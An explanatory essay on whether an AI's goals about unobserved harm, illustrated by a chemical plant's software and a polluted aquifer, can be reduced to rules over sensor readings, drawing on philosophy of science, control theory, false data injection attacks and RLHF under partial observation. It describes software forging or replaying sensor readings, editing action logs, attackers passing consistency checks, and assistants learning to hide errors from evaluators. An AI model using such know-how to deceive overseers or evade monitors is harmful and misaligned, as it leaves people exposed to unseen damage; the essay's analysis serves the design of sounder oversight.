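Hempel turned these results into an argument against hidden terms in general. Suppose the purpose of a theory is to connect observations with other observations. If its hidden terms serve that purpose, Craig's method shows that scientists could make the same connections without them. If they don't serve that purpose, they are unnecessary anyway. Skinner had made a similar complaint about psychology. If an observable event causes an inner state, and the inner state causes observable behaviour, psychologists might as well study how the behaviour depends on the event and skip the inner state.

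Hempel did not accept the conclusion, because he thought the argument wrongly treated deduction as a theory's only purpose. He gave the example of white phosphorus, which smells of garlic, burns the skin, and dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether. It also has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in warmer air. Hempel counted "white phosphorus" and the ignition temperature as theoretical and the rest as observable. No observable prediction can be deduced from this theory, because each of the five observable properties could have some other cause. But a chemist who found all five in one lump would conclude that it was probably phosphorus and keep it cool to prevent a fire. The chemist infers a hidden fact from observations by induction, then uses that fact to predict a new observation. Craig's version of the theory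 contains only logical truths and gives the chemist no reason to expect a fire. Hempel added that theories with hidden terms are far simpler and suggest new lines of research.

This is a good answer to Craig, but it works less well against an observation law. A world model supplies probabilities, and summing them over the hidden states preserves every probability that concerns only observations. The chance of a flame given the five symptoms is the chance of all six together divided by the chance of the five, and the observation law contains both numbers, so the chemist can still make the prediction. But the modeller loses simplicity. In a world model, one variable for the condition of the river can replace an enormous table of readings, and an engineer who learns that the sensor has a fault can change one part of the model and leave the rest alone.

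A better reason to keep the hidden terms at the plant is that the dilemma is about prediction. Skinner could propose skipping the inner state because he wanted to predict and control behaviour. The plant's designers want a clean river and care about readings mainly as evidence about it, so skipping the river would omit what they set out to protect.

### Newman's objection

Some philosophers have hoped to defend belief in a hidden world by claiming to know less about it. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the physical world behind our perceptions, meaning the pattern in which its parts are related, but not what those parts are like in themselves. A Ramsey sentence seems ideal for stating such knowledge. According to Mapping Ignorance, structural realists read it as the claim that the hidden properties exist, though all we know about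 them is that they fit the pattern.

The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that knowing only the structure of the hidden world is hardly knowledge. Given enough things, you can always arrange them into whatever pattern you like, because any way of grouping them counts as a relation. So if you say that the hidden world has a certain structure, you are saying only that it contains enough things. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

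In the toy theory, X has to include every dumping day and no days with clean readings. If the sensor did read dirty on every dumping day, you can meet both conditions by letting X be the set of days with dirty readings, without knowing anything about the river. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true whenever the observable prediction "if W then R" is true, even though it seems to imply that there is something in the world between the dumping and the readings.

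Requiring X to be a real property with real causes and effects excludes an arbitrary list of days, but someone then has to say which properties are real, and structure alone can't settle that. The requirement also doesn't exclude the tint from the dye. Dumping causes the tint, the tint causes the dirty reading, and nothing in the pattern distinguishes the tint from damage. If a designer told the software to minimise "whatever dumping causes that makes the sensor read dirty", it might stop using the dye and go on dumping.

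### Believing and protecting

Bas van Fraassen revived empiricism in *The Scientific Image* (1980) without trying to translate claims about hidden things into claims about observations. He accepted that claims about electrons mean what they appear to mean and are true or false. His view, constructive empiricism, is that science aims only for theories that are empirically adequate, meaning right about everything observable. A scientist can accept and use such a theory while remaining agnostic about what it says about unobservable things.

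Even if science needs nothing beyond the observable, it doesn't follow that a chemical plant's rules need only cover its sensor readings. Van Fraassen counted something as observable if people could perceive it without instruments in the right circumstances, whether or not anyone ever does. Jupiter's moons are observable because a traveller who got close enough would see them. Sick cattle and families with stomach cramps are also observable by this standard, even if the plant has no sensor that responds to either. A theory that predicted every sensor reading correctly but was wrong about the cattle would therefore not be empirically adequate.

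Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism needs a line between the observable and the unobservable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several arguments that philosophers made in the 1960s, well before his book, against the line as earlier empiricists such as Carnap drew it. Peter Achinstein pointed out that physicists can observe electrons in a cloud chamber, and that better instruments keep adding to what can be observed. Grover Maxwell argued that anyone who excludes instruments must also say that people who wear glasses don't observe what they see through them. Carnap had already agreed that the line isn't sharp. He saw a continuum from direct perception to very indirect measurement, and philosophers chose where to divide it. Van Fraassen later answered that a vague distinction can still be a good one, since there are clear cases at either end, and that the limits of observation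 are those of the human body.

For the plant's software, the line between observable and unobservable is precise but rather arbitrary, since it falls wherever the engineers connected a sensor. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with the pan of wax, adding an infrared camera made the wax's heat largely observable to the robot. Unplugging the camera would make the heat mostly unobservable again, though the wax would be just as hot. If only observable harm counted as harm, the engineers could eliminate a harm by removing a sensor.

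A view about what to believe could settle what to protect if it showed that claims about undetected damage had no meaning, because then there would be nothing to protect. Strict empiricists held such a view, but it required translating those claims into claims about observations, which Carnap, Lewis and others failed to do. Van Fraassen's position is much easier to defend, but it only recommends agnosticism about what people could not observe. Agnosticism gives people no reason to stop caring about possible harm, and someone who has no idea whether a well is poisoned would still not give the water to a child.

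The plant's sensors are not the only source of evidence about aquifers. Geologists and chemists have studied other aquifers, and the 95% chance of damage in the software's model can come from their work. An empiricist might still object that the concern is idle because nobody could have grounds for preferring one of two plans that lead to the same readings. But this other research can provide such grounds, and a constructive empiricist can accept its theories and plan with them. The observation law for the plant's own sensor leaves out the 95% estimate, even though it is in the model.

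People also act for the sake of things they will never observe. A parent who buys life insurance will not be there when it pays out. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. He expected many to refuse it because they want to do things, not just experience doing them. Hedonists, who think that only experiences have value, can reply that this preference is a mistake. But even they have to count the experiences of the people who drink from the aquifer, which the software does not observe.

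## When do a safe plan and a harmful plan predict the same observations?

A rule over sensor readings could exclude every hidden harm without being a translation of "harm", just as a smoke alarm can protect a house even though nobody can translate "fire" into claims about alarms. This works as long as the harmful plans lead to different readings from the safe plans that the designer wants to keep. Whether they do depends on the sensors, the world and the plans the agent can find, and engineers can often determine this exactly.

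### The basic limit

Write L(p) for the observation law of a plan p. An observation-only constraint is then a function f that takes an observation law and returns "accept" or "reject". The central result is this:

> A constraint on predicted observations alone can accept the safe plan s and reject every harmful plan if and only if no harmful plan has the same probability distribution over predicted observations as s.

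To prove this, first suppose that some harmful plan h has the same law as s, so L(h) = L(s). Then f(L(h)) = f(L(s)) for every f, so any constraint that accepts s also accepts h. Now suppose that no harmful plan has the same law as s. Then the constraint that accepts exactly the plans whose law is L(s) accepts s and rejects every harmful plan.

The proof is short because it assumes nothing about f, which could be a simple threshold or a large neural network. At the plant, no such constraint can separate treatment from the aquifer plan, since both give a 0.98 chance of a clean reading each day. A designer could exclude the replay plan, which always produces a clean reading, by accepting only plans whose chance of a clean reading lies between 0.95 and 0.99. But the software might find a better forgery, such as a recording with dirty readings spliced in at random on 2% of days, which would give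 the same probability distribution of readings as treatment.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, ran an experiment in which the limit applies exactly. Mohammadi simulated a customer-support desk, planted single faults in correct runs and asked a language model to find them. Four categories of fault left the final reply unchanged. In one, for example, the desk issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Given only the customer's request and the final reply, the model flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in each of these categories. However, in all 151 pairs compared, it gave the same verdict on the faulty run and the matching faultless run, so its verdicts did not distinguish between them. When told to check every step, the same model caught all the faults in these categories and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. People who test a rule only on harmful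 cases can easily miss this problem, because a rule that rejects harmful and safe cases equally often can still reject half of the harmful ones.

Testers who want to know an AI system's aims face the same limit. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that systems with different aims can behave identically throughout an evaluation and differently outside it. A system may adapt its behaviour to the evaluation, so the gap in the evidence is not necessarily an accident of which data the testers collected.

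### Plans that look almost alike

Two laws can also be close without being equal. The total variation distance d between laws P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Suppose that an inspector reads a sequence of observations o and accepts the plan with probability r(o). The difference between the chances of accepting the two plans is

Σ r(o) × [P(o) − Q(o)],

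summed over all possible sequences. The inspector makes this as large as possible by always accepting when P(o) is greater than Q(o) and never accepting otherwise, and the sum is then exactly d. So any rule that reads only observations accepts the two plans with probabilities at most d apart.

For treatment and the original replay plan, d is 0.02 after one day and grows over time. If spills from the upstream farm are independent from day to day, treatment gives n clean readings in a row with probability 0.98ⁿ, while the replay always gives clean readings. So d is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 0.45 after 30 days, 0.87 after 100 days and more than 0.999 after a year. An inspector who rejected any year without a dirty reading would catch every such replay and wrongly reject treatment about once in 1,600 years. For the aquifer plan, d stays at zero however long the inspector waits.

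This bound applies to rules that use actual observations or a simulated sample of them. A constraint on the predicted distribution itself can separate close plans more sharply. For example, a cut-off of 0.99 separates 0.98 from 1.00. But this works only if the world model is accurate to within the gap between the plans. If the model's estimate of the farm's spills is wrong by two percentage points, the designer can't rely on the cut-off.

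### Where the limit does no damage

The limit does not matter if every harmful plan leaves a distinct trace, as in the plant with a single outlet pipe and a protected sensor. The designer has to show this for every plan the software could find, which is much harder than showing it for the harmful plans people have already thought of.

A designer can also give up the safe plans that look like harmful ones. A bank might refuse all cash payments because some conceal theft, and honest customers can pay by card instead. The loss would be greater at the chemical plant. The farm goes on spilling whether or not the plant runs, so a rule that rejects every plan with the same law as the aquifer plan also rejects treatment and even shutting the plant down.

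Some ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't affect which action is best. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) gives the example of a simulated object whose orientation is hidden from a planner that receives only positions in a plane. Two orientations that mirror each other across that plane can produce identical histories. If the same action is best for both, the planner loses nothing by not knowing which is real. If the best actions conflict, even a planner with a perfect model must do worse than it could with full information. A chemist at the plant may not need to know which of two harmless salts is in the river, but a family deciding whether to drink from the well needs to know whether it is poisoned.

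### Meters that agree with each other

Engineers often look for tampering by checking whether several instruments agree. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can pass this check. A grid's control centre estimates quantities such as voltage angles from meter readings. In the simplified linear model that engineers often use, the readings are

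z = Hx + e,

where x is the hidden state, e is the meters' error and H is a table of numbers that depends on the layout of the grid. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. It then calculates the residual, which is the size of the difference between the actual readings z and the readings Hx̂ that the estimate implies. A large residual sets off an alarm.

Suppose a grid has one hidden quantity, x, and three noise-free meters. The third meter shows twice the value of x, so H = (1, 1, 2). The true value of x is 5, but an attacker wants the control centre to believe it is 8.

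| What the attacker does | Readings | Best estimate of x | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5, 5, 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Adds 3 to the first meter only | 8, 5, 10 | 5.5 | about 2.7 |
| Adds 3, 3 and 6 to the three meters | 8, 8, 16 | 8 | 0 |

Changing one meter creates a conflict with the others, but changing all three in the right proportions does not. In general, the attacker picks an error c and adds Hc to the readings. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the gap becomes

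(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is exactly what it was before. The false readings in the last row are the honest readings of a different grid, one in which x really is 8. The consistency check can establish only that some state of the grid would explain the readings.

Liu and colleagues make two demanding assumptions, that the attacker knows H and can alter the necessary meters. If the attacker could not alter the third meter in the example, 2c would have to be zero and the attack would be impossible. But the attacker may not need many meters. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, altering 10 was usually enough to insert a chosen error into one state variable. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, extended the result to the more realistic nonlinear model. They found that the limit on detection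 comes from the set of readings that the physics allows, and does not depend on the attacker knowing the grid in detail. Any false readings within that set may pass.

The same equation covers unobserved damage. Suppose x has a second component for the groundwater and no meter responds to it, so its column in H is all zeros. Then a change c that affects only the groundwater gives Hc = 0. The attacker does not need to add anything to the readings, because the damage does not alter them.

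### Readings over time

A series of readings can reveal things that a single one cannot. Let r be the pollution in the river and g the pollution in the groundwater, and suppose that each day

- r(next day) = 0.5 × r + k × g
- g(next day) = 0.9 × g

The sensor reads r perfectly, and k is the rate at which groundwater seeps into the river. The river starts clean, with 10 units of pollution underground. If k is 0.1, the sensor reads 0, then 1, then 1.4, and an engineer who knows the equations can calculate how much pollution is underground. If k is zero, the sensor reads 0 forever.

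Control engineers call a system observable if different starting states always lead to different readings at some point. The invented plant is observable when k is 0.1 and unobservable when k is zero. For linear systems, engineers can test this by looking for an unobservable mode, which is a pattern in the hidden state that only grows, shrinks or oscillates and never affects a sensor. With k at zero, pollution that is only in the groundwater is such a pattern, because it shrinks by a tenth each day and contributes nothing to r.

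*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) applies this approach to deliberate attacks on linear systems. The attacker can disturb the physical process, falsify the readings or do both. An attack is undetectable if the resulting readings match those of some normal run, possibly from a different starting state. A monitor that checks each moment separately can't detect any attack on the physical process alone, because the readings still match the state the process is in. A monitor that knows how the system changes over time is much harder to evade, because the readings must also be consistent from one moment to the next. Undetectable attacks can still exist, however, and the paper describes one that steals water from a reservoir in a model of a municipal water network.

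Pasqualetti and colleagues also considered monitors that inject a secret test signal into the system. This exposes a simple replay, because an old recording contains no trace of the new signal. However, they proved that it does not eliminate undetectable attacks. In a linear system, the response to the test signal and the effect of the attack add together, so an attacker can leave the genuine response in place and cancel only the evidence of the attack. They concluded that replay is not the worst case. They assume the attacker knows the system's equations and its full state at all times. That is a strong assumption for a human saboteur, but less so for planning software that operates the valves and already has a model of the plant.

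### States made of predictions

In control theory, the hidden state exists whether or not anyone can observe it. Predictive state representations, the models without latent states mentioned earlier, remove this assumption. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) introduced these models, in which the state is a set of predictions about tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "open valve 3 and read clean, then wait and read dirty". Its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions, given the history so far.

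There are infinitely many tests, but an agent does not have to store a prediction for each one. In the linear version, it stores predictions for a small core set of tests and calculates every other prediction as a weighted sum of them. Baisero and Amato note that the core set never needs more tests than an equivalent model has hidden states, and it may need fewer.

If we leave tampering aside, the river and the aquifer at the plant can each be clean or polluted, which gives four hidden states. The sensor responds only to the river, so any test has the same probability whether or not the aquifer is polluted. Two core tests are then enough, for instance "the next reading is clean" and "the next reading is dirty". The predictive state merges "clean river, clean aquifer" with "clean river, polluted aquifer". This loses no predictive accuracy, but it means that a rule written over the predictive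 state cannot forbid polluting the aquifer.

The key idea in *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) is that if you know the expected outcomes of all possible tests, you know everything about the state. This is much more plausible if the tests include drilling a well. In practice, the tests consist of actions and observations available to the agent, and the plant's software cannot drill. If it could, the two aquifer states would give different predictions for the test "drill and find clean water", even under a plan that never involved drilling. A predictive state therefore contains more than the observation law of one plan, because it also covers actions that the agent will not take.

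### Human evaluators who see part of the picture

Developers train many chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of outputs, a program estimates from their choices how much they value each output, and the developers train the AI system to score highly by that estimate. In this case a person's observations decide what the system learns. Earlier theory assumed that the person sees everything that matters. If G(s) is the value of a sequence of states s, the person prefers s to s′ with probability

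σ(β × [G(s) − G(s′)]),

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability and β measures how consistent the person is. With enough comparisons, the program can recover G up to a constant.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, changed one assumption. Their evaluator receives only observations o, forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened, and compares average values under that belief. If the program still assumes that the evaluator sees everything, it learns how good the behaviour looks. Let J be the true average value of a policy, meaning the AI's way of choosing actions, and let J_obs be its average value as it appears to the evaluator. Then

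J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻,

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the behaviour and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it.

If a policy that looks best and a truly best policy each fall short by the other's standard, the one that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. The evaluator therefore either overestimates it more or underestimates it less than the truly best policy. Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the system sacrifices real value to make a good impression. They prove that at least one must occur when a given state always produces the same observation.

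In their examples, an assistant that can hide error messages installs software while a person reads the log. If the log doesn't mention a package, the person cannot tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. In one example, the person is not suspicious enough, and the assistant learns to hide errors. In the other, the log shows nothing after a successful installation, and a person who distrusts the missing output teaches the assistant to produce a long log that they would rather not read. So making evaluators more suspicious can replace one problem with the other.

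The gap between J_obs and J disappears in one unrealistic case, where the evaluator knows the AI's exact policy and reasons perfectly about its effects. That evaluator could give correct feedback on average without seeing any observations.

### Feedback that fits opposite values

A program can do better by accounting for the evaluator's beliefs, but it may still be unable to work out what the evaluator values. Suppose an evaluator at the plant who sees a clean reading always thinks there is a 90% chance the software treated the waste and a 10% chance it used the aquifer. The program tries to infer the evaluator's values from their feedback on clean readings.

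| Value of treatment | Value of using the aquifer | Average after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −90 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | 90 | −0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 0 |

All three sets of values lead to the same feedback, although software that adopted the third would poison the aquifer on purpose. Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as the set of changes to the values that some assignment of rewards to states could produce and that average out to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes. These changes leave the feedback the same, so more comparisons of the same sort cannot reduce the ambiguity.

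In other settings the ambiguity is zero, and small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs then lead to only small mistakes about their values. The team tested standard RLHF and a version that accounts for partial observation on four variants of the software-installation examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the other version found it three times. The team attributed one of these successes to luck, because the theory had predicted that some ambiguity would remain.

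### Later work on partial feedback

*RLHS* (2025) argues that even people who have seen everything so far give misleading feedback when they predict the consequences badly. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that, in a study, priming people with different ideas about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. An evaluator's belief that the software uses the aquifer 10% of the time is therefore not a stable number that a programmer can look up.

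An assistant can also interfere with a person's observations without deceiving them. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), an assistant that shares the person's goals sometimes hides information because changing what the person sees is its only way to communicate something it knows. This can help the person, but it also destroys useful information. The assistant may also interfere to find out what the person prefers, but this reason disappears if the person can tell it directly.

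In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) model people's beliefs about features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball, because people do not form beliefs about entire sequences of states. In an early simulation, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought that the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. A program that accounted for this mistake could treat their praise as praise for grasping. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs, across all the observations they might receive, are varied enough to build up every combination of features that can really occur. They suggest using large general-purpose AI models to estimate these beliefs, but have not tested the idea.

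At the plant, a designer could meet this condition by also asking the evaluator about simulated cases in which the aquifer is plainly polluted. The three rows of the table would then give different answers (−90, 0 and 90), so the program would learn that the evaluator wants clean groundwater. However, it still could not tell from a clean reading whether the groundwater is clean.

To tell a safe plan from a harmful one when both predict the same observations, the program needs other evidence, some of which may come from the history. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) compares reward models that score each observation separately with models that score a belief built from the whole history. The second method can distinguish cases with the same current observation, such as a clean reading after the aquifer valve has opened and a clean reading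 after it has stayed shut. But the belief comes from a learned model of how the world changes, and errors in that model carry over into the belief and then into the estimated rewards. If the model has never learned where the valve leads, the record that it opened will not help distinguish the two cases.

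## Can a penalty on hidden harm be rewritten as a rule over histories?

A penalty on hidden harm can be rewritten as a rule over histories if the world model stays fixed and the history includes the agent's actions. A designer can then replace any score over hidden states with a score over histories without changing how the agent ranks its plans. This looks much like the translation that Carnap and Lewis failed to find. The proof takes only a few lines, and it is a serious challenge to the view that goals about hidden states must make an agent behave differently from goals about histories. However, the new scores come from the world model, including the parts that no one can check against any reading.

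### Averaging over the hidden states

Let s be a whole course of hidden states, h a full history of actions and observations, and U(s) the designer's score for what really happened. The replacement is

U′(h) = E[U | h] = Σ P(s | h) × U(s),

where the sum runs over every course the hidden states could have taken. In words, U′(h) is the average score of the courses that might lie behind h, weighted by how probable h makes them.

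This works only if P(s | h) is the same whatever plan produced h. Otherwise U′ would depend on the plan as well as the history. Write π(a₂ | h₁) for the chance that a plan picks action a₂ after history h₁, and so on. The chance of getting s and h together is then

P(s, h | π) = [π(a₁) × π(a₂ | h₁) × …] × [P(s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₁) × O(o₁ | s₁) × …].

Only the first bracket depends on the plan, and it contains no hidden states. The second bracket depends on the world. P(s | h) is this product divided by the sum of all such products for the same history. Every term in the sum has the same first bracket, so it cancels. If two plans lead to the same history, beliefs about what is hidden should therefore be the same under both.

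The rest is bookkeeping:

E[U | π] = Σ P(h | π) × [Σ P(s | h) × U(s)] = Σ P(h | π) × U′(h) = E[U′ | π].

The outer sums run over histories. Every plan has the same expected value under U′ as under U, so a planner makes the same choices whichever it maximises. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the same result for rewards that arrive at every step, and for an agent that is unsure which of several models is true.

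The cancellation assumes that whoever picks the actions knows only the history. Suppose a human operator has seen a geological survey and opens the aquifer valve only where the rock is sealed. An open valve is then evidence of sealed rock, so anyone who reads the operator's log has to account for the operator's habits.

A limit on the probability of damage goes through in the same way. Let U be 1 if there is damage and 0 if there is none. U′(h) is then the chance of damage given the history, which we can call q(h). "Probability of damage at most 0.05" becomes

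Σ P(h | π) × q(h) ≤ 0.05.

A plan can lower this average only by lowering the chance of damage in the model. Forging a reading doesn't help, because the forgery is one of the actions in h. But the limit applies to the average, so a plan with a 4% chance of leading to a history where damage is certain still passes, as it did under the original rule. Keeping q(h) below 0.05 in every possible history would require a stricter rule.

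The averaging also has to come after the penalty is computed for each possible leak. Suppose the penalty is the square of the tonnes leaked, and some history makes leaks of 0 and 10 tonnes equally likely. The correct penalty for that history is the average of 0 and 100, which is 50. Squaring the average leak gives 25, and a planner using that figure would take too many gambles.

### Beliefs as a summary of the history

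Engineers have relied on a close relative of this result for decades. They replace the history with a belief, a list of the probabilities of each current state given everything the agent has done and seen. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits the idea to Åström (1965). With b for the belief, the reward for taking action a becomes

r(b, a) = Σ b(s) × r(s, a),

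as *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) writes it. This turns a problem with hidden states into one where the agent always knows the state it is in, since it always knows its own belief. *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information* (2026) does the same with costs, and notes that over a limited number of steps the agent loses nothing by choosing its actions from the belief alone.

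*A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) points out that the belief, unlike the latest observation, summarises the full record of actions and observations without loss.

The belief is enough because the agent is maximising a plain average. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) explains that agents with other attitudes to risk may also need to know their accumulated costs, even if they can see the true state. Suppose the plant loses its licence if it spills more than 100 litres in a year. The software can't work out how close it is to the limit just from knowing how clean the river is today. A rule over whole histories avoids this problem because the history contains everything the software could use to estimate past spills.

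### The plant with and without its actions

At the plant, a one-day history is an action followed by a reading, such as "treat, clean". If the reading carries no further information about damage once the plan is known, then q(h) is 0.01 for every history that begins with treatment and 0.95 for every history that begins with either kind of dumping. The rewritten rule allows treatment and rejects both dumping plans, as the rule over hidden states did.

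Now delete the actions, so that a history is only "clean" or "dirty". The chance of damage given a clean reading depends on which plan probably produced it. If all three plans are equally likely beforehand, it is

(0.98 × 0.01 + 1.00 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.95) / (0.98 + 1.00 + 0.98) ≈ 0.64.

This figure is the same whichever plan the software used. A dirty reading gives 0.48 and is the better news because it shows that nobody is replaying old data.

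| Plan | Average of q(h), actions included | Average of q(h), readings only |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the waste | 0.01 | 0.636 |
| Replay old readings | 0.95 | 0.639 |
| Dump in the aquifer | 0.95 | 0.636 |

If the history contains only readings, a limit of 0.05 on the chance of damage rejects all three plans. But if a more trusting designer starts with a probability of 98% for treatment and 1% for each kind of dumping, a clean reading puts the chance of damage at about 0.03, and all three plans pass. The proof fails here because the history no longer includes the plan's actions, so calculating P(s | h) requires a guess about which plan the software is following. If the software then searches for the cheapest acceptable plan, a trusting guess will be badly wrong.

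Actions matter even in much simpler tasks. *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* considers an agent meant to gather all the blue blocks in a room. Rewarding it for seeing blue might work if it can only move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint. A score over histories could distinguish painting from carrying if the history includes what the agent did with the brush.

During planning, the software has direct access to the actions it is evaluating, so it doesn't need a log. An inspector who applies the rule afterwards needs a log of the actions taken and has to trust it. If the software can change "open valve 7" to "treat" in the log, the inspector will calculate 0.01 for a poisoned aquifer.

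### Two models with the same readings

So far the world model has been fixed. In this model, the porous model, waste spreads through the aquifer and the chance of damage is 0.95. Suppose another engineer builds a sealed model, in which a layer of clay traps the waste and the chance of damage is 0.02. The two models predict the same readings for every plan.

If the designer computes q(h) from the sealed model, the aquifer plan scores 0.02, below the limit of 0.05, and passes. The rewriting formula, the limit and the predicted observations are the same as before, and only a claim about underground clay has changed.

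The software could hedge by giving the porous model some probability w. The chance of damage from the aquifer plan is then

0.95 × w + 0.02 × (1 − w) = 0.02 + 0.93 × w,

which is below 0.05 only if w is below about 3.2%. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two models by how much better one predicted the reading than the other. Here that ratio is always 1, so a century of readings leaves w exactly where it started. Only evidence from outside the plant's own history can change it.

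Kosoy gives a more extreme example of the same problem. An agent has two buttons and always sees the same thing. One button leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but which is which depends on which of the agent's two models is correct. If the agent thinks the models are equally likely, the rewritten reward is always ½, so it has no reason to prefer either button. Indifference is right for an agent that knows nothing about the buttons, but it hides how much the agent loses by not knowing. Suppose the starting state is also worth ½ and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The agent can expect a total of 5, while someone who knew the right button would get 9.5.

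This difference of 4.5 is called regret, and Kosoy shows that rewriting does not preserve it. In the rewritten problem, even the well-informed agent is scored with the ignorant agent's estimate of ½, so it also gets 5 and the regret disappears. A designer who judged the plant's software by its regret under U′ could conclude that the software was doing as well as possible, even though a geological survey would have shown that it was poisoning people.

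Kosoy regards the button example as pathological, and compares it to a donor who cares about the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to anything. Kosoy suggests attaching rewards only to states that differ in their observable consequences for the agent. For the plant's software, a clean aquifer and a polluted one would then count as the same state, as they do in a predictive state representation. That seems reasonable for the monster but much less so for the aquifer, because the people who drink the water will notice the difference even if the software never detects it.

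### Is the rewritten rule still about observations?

A penalty on hidden harm can be rewritten in the form of a rule over histories. The rule takes only actions and observations as inputs, and an agent that follows it behaves exactly like one that cares about the hidden states. A commenter on *The Pointers Problem*, a post by the AI researcher John Wentworth, derives the same result and concludes that you can't tell from behaviour alone which kind of preference an agent has. A commenter on *locality of goals*, a post about how far from a system you must look to check whether it has met its goal, argues that there are no goals about the environment at all, because a system can only check its inputs, its outputs and its own internal state.

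That is true of checking, but a rule also needs numbers, and these can't be worked out from observations. A statistician who knew the observation law of every plan the software could follow still couldn't say whether q(h) for the aquifer plan is 0.95 or 0.02, because the porous and sealed models share all those laws. A tide table doesn't mention the moon either, but unlike the plant's rule, it can be rebuilt from past observations.

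Requiring a score to be a function of histories also excludes very little. Kosoy remarks that rewards that may depend on the history can make any policy optimal. For a policy that never acts at random, you could award a point each time the agent does what that policy would have done. So being able to write a concern for groundwater as a function of histories doesn't show that it was a concern about histories.

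U′ is most naturally described as having the latent model compiled into it. Like a Ramsey sentence, which drops a theory's word for damage but keeps the theory's structure, U′ drops the word but keeps the 95% estimate. If geologists discover that the treated waste is also toxic, an engineer with the original U can correct the model without changing the goal, but an engineer with only a table of U′ has to recalculate the table, which requires the hidden states.

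The table would also be enormous. With three possible actions and two possible readings a day, a 30-day month has 6³⁰ possible histories, or about 2 × 10²³. Kosoy warns that a general-purpose learning algorithm may do much worse because of this extra complexity, since it cannot exploit the simpler structure of the original reward.

### The ship that crosses the horizon

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes harm and benefit that nobody on Earth could ever observe. A ship leaves for a distant supercluster at nearly the speed of light, and its passengers found a colony after the accelerating expansion of the universe has put them too far away for any signal from them to reach Earth. Yudkowsky asks whether the launch is worth the effort for the sake of the people who will live there, or whether we should think the ship stops existing on the way.

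The ship's builders can affect the colony, but the colony can never affect them. The same is true of the plant's software and the aquifer. Suppose the builders can install a sound air recycler or a cheap one that will fail a year after the ship crosses the horizon. Everything they will ever observe is the same either way, so a constraint on observations alone cannot favour the sound recycler. A rule over histories can, because the history includes which recycler they installed, and under their model the cheap one leads to the colonists suffocating.

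This depends on the model continuing past the horizon. A rival model in which ships vanish when they cross it predicts the same observations, and under that model the cheap recycler harms nobody. Yudkowsky replies that the rival needs an additional law. People believe the known laws of physics because those laws are simple and fit a mass of evidence, and the laws imply that the ship carries on. By Yudkowsky's measures of simplicity, the size of the universe doesn't lower a theory's prior probability, but each additional bit needed to state its laws halves it. If the law that makes ships vanish took 100 bits to state, the rival model would start out about 10³⁰ times less likely.

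Some readers were unconvinced. One asked what the argument was for if both sides expect the same experiences. The recycler is one answer, since the two sides would build different ships. Another reader thought a sealed box programmed to torture someone for 50 years and then destroy all the evidence would be plainly bad. A third objected that physicists established the conservation of energy only in cases they could examine, so it can't be used to show that something survives where nobody can examine it. The warning is fair, but every prediction applies old evidence to a case nobody has examined yet. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky treats the ship's survival as true but untestable.

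Simplicity helps much less with the aquifer. The porous and sealed models have the same laws of physics and differ only in whether there is clay under one valve. Yudkowsky distinguishes between invisible things that follow from well-tested laws and extra invisible facts, and recommends leaving the prior probability of the extra facts unaltered. The ship's survival follows from the laws, but the clay is an extra fact, so unless there is geological evidence, the software keeps whatever value of w its designers gave it.

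### The experience machine

The rewriting can also be tested on the tank in Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), which gives people made-to-order experiences that they think are actually happening. Suppose you want to write a great poem. The machine can give you exactly the experiences of a great poet, so a rule over experiences alone would rate your life and the poet's equally. But the full history begins with the action "plug in", after which you almost certainly write nothing. If U rewards only real poems, U′ gives that history almost no value.

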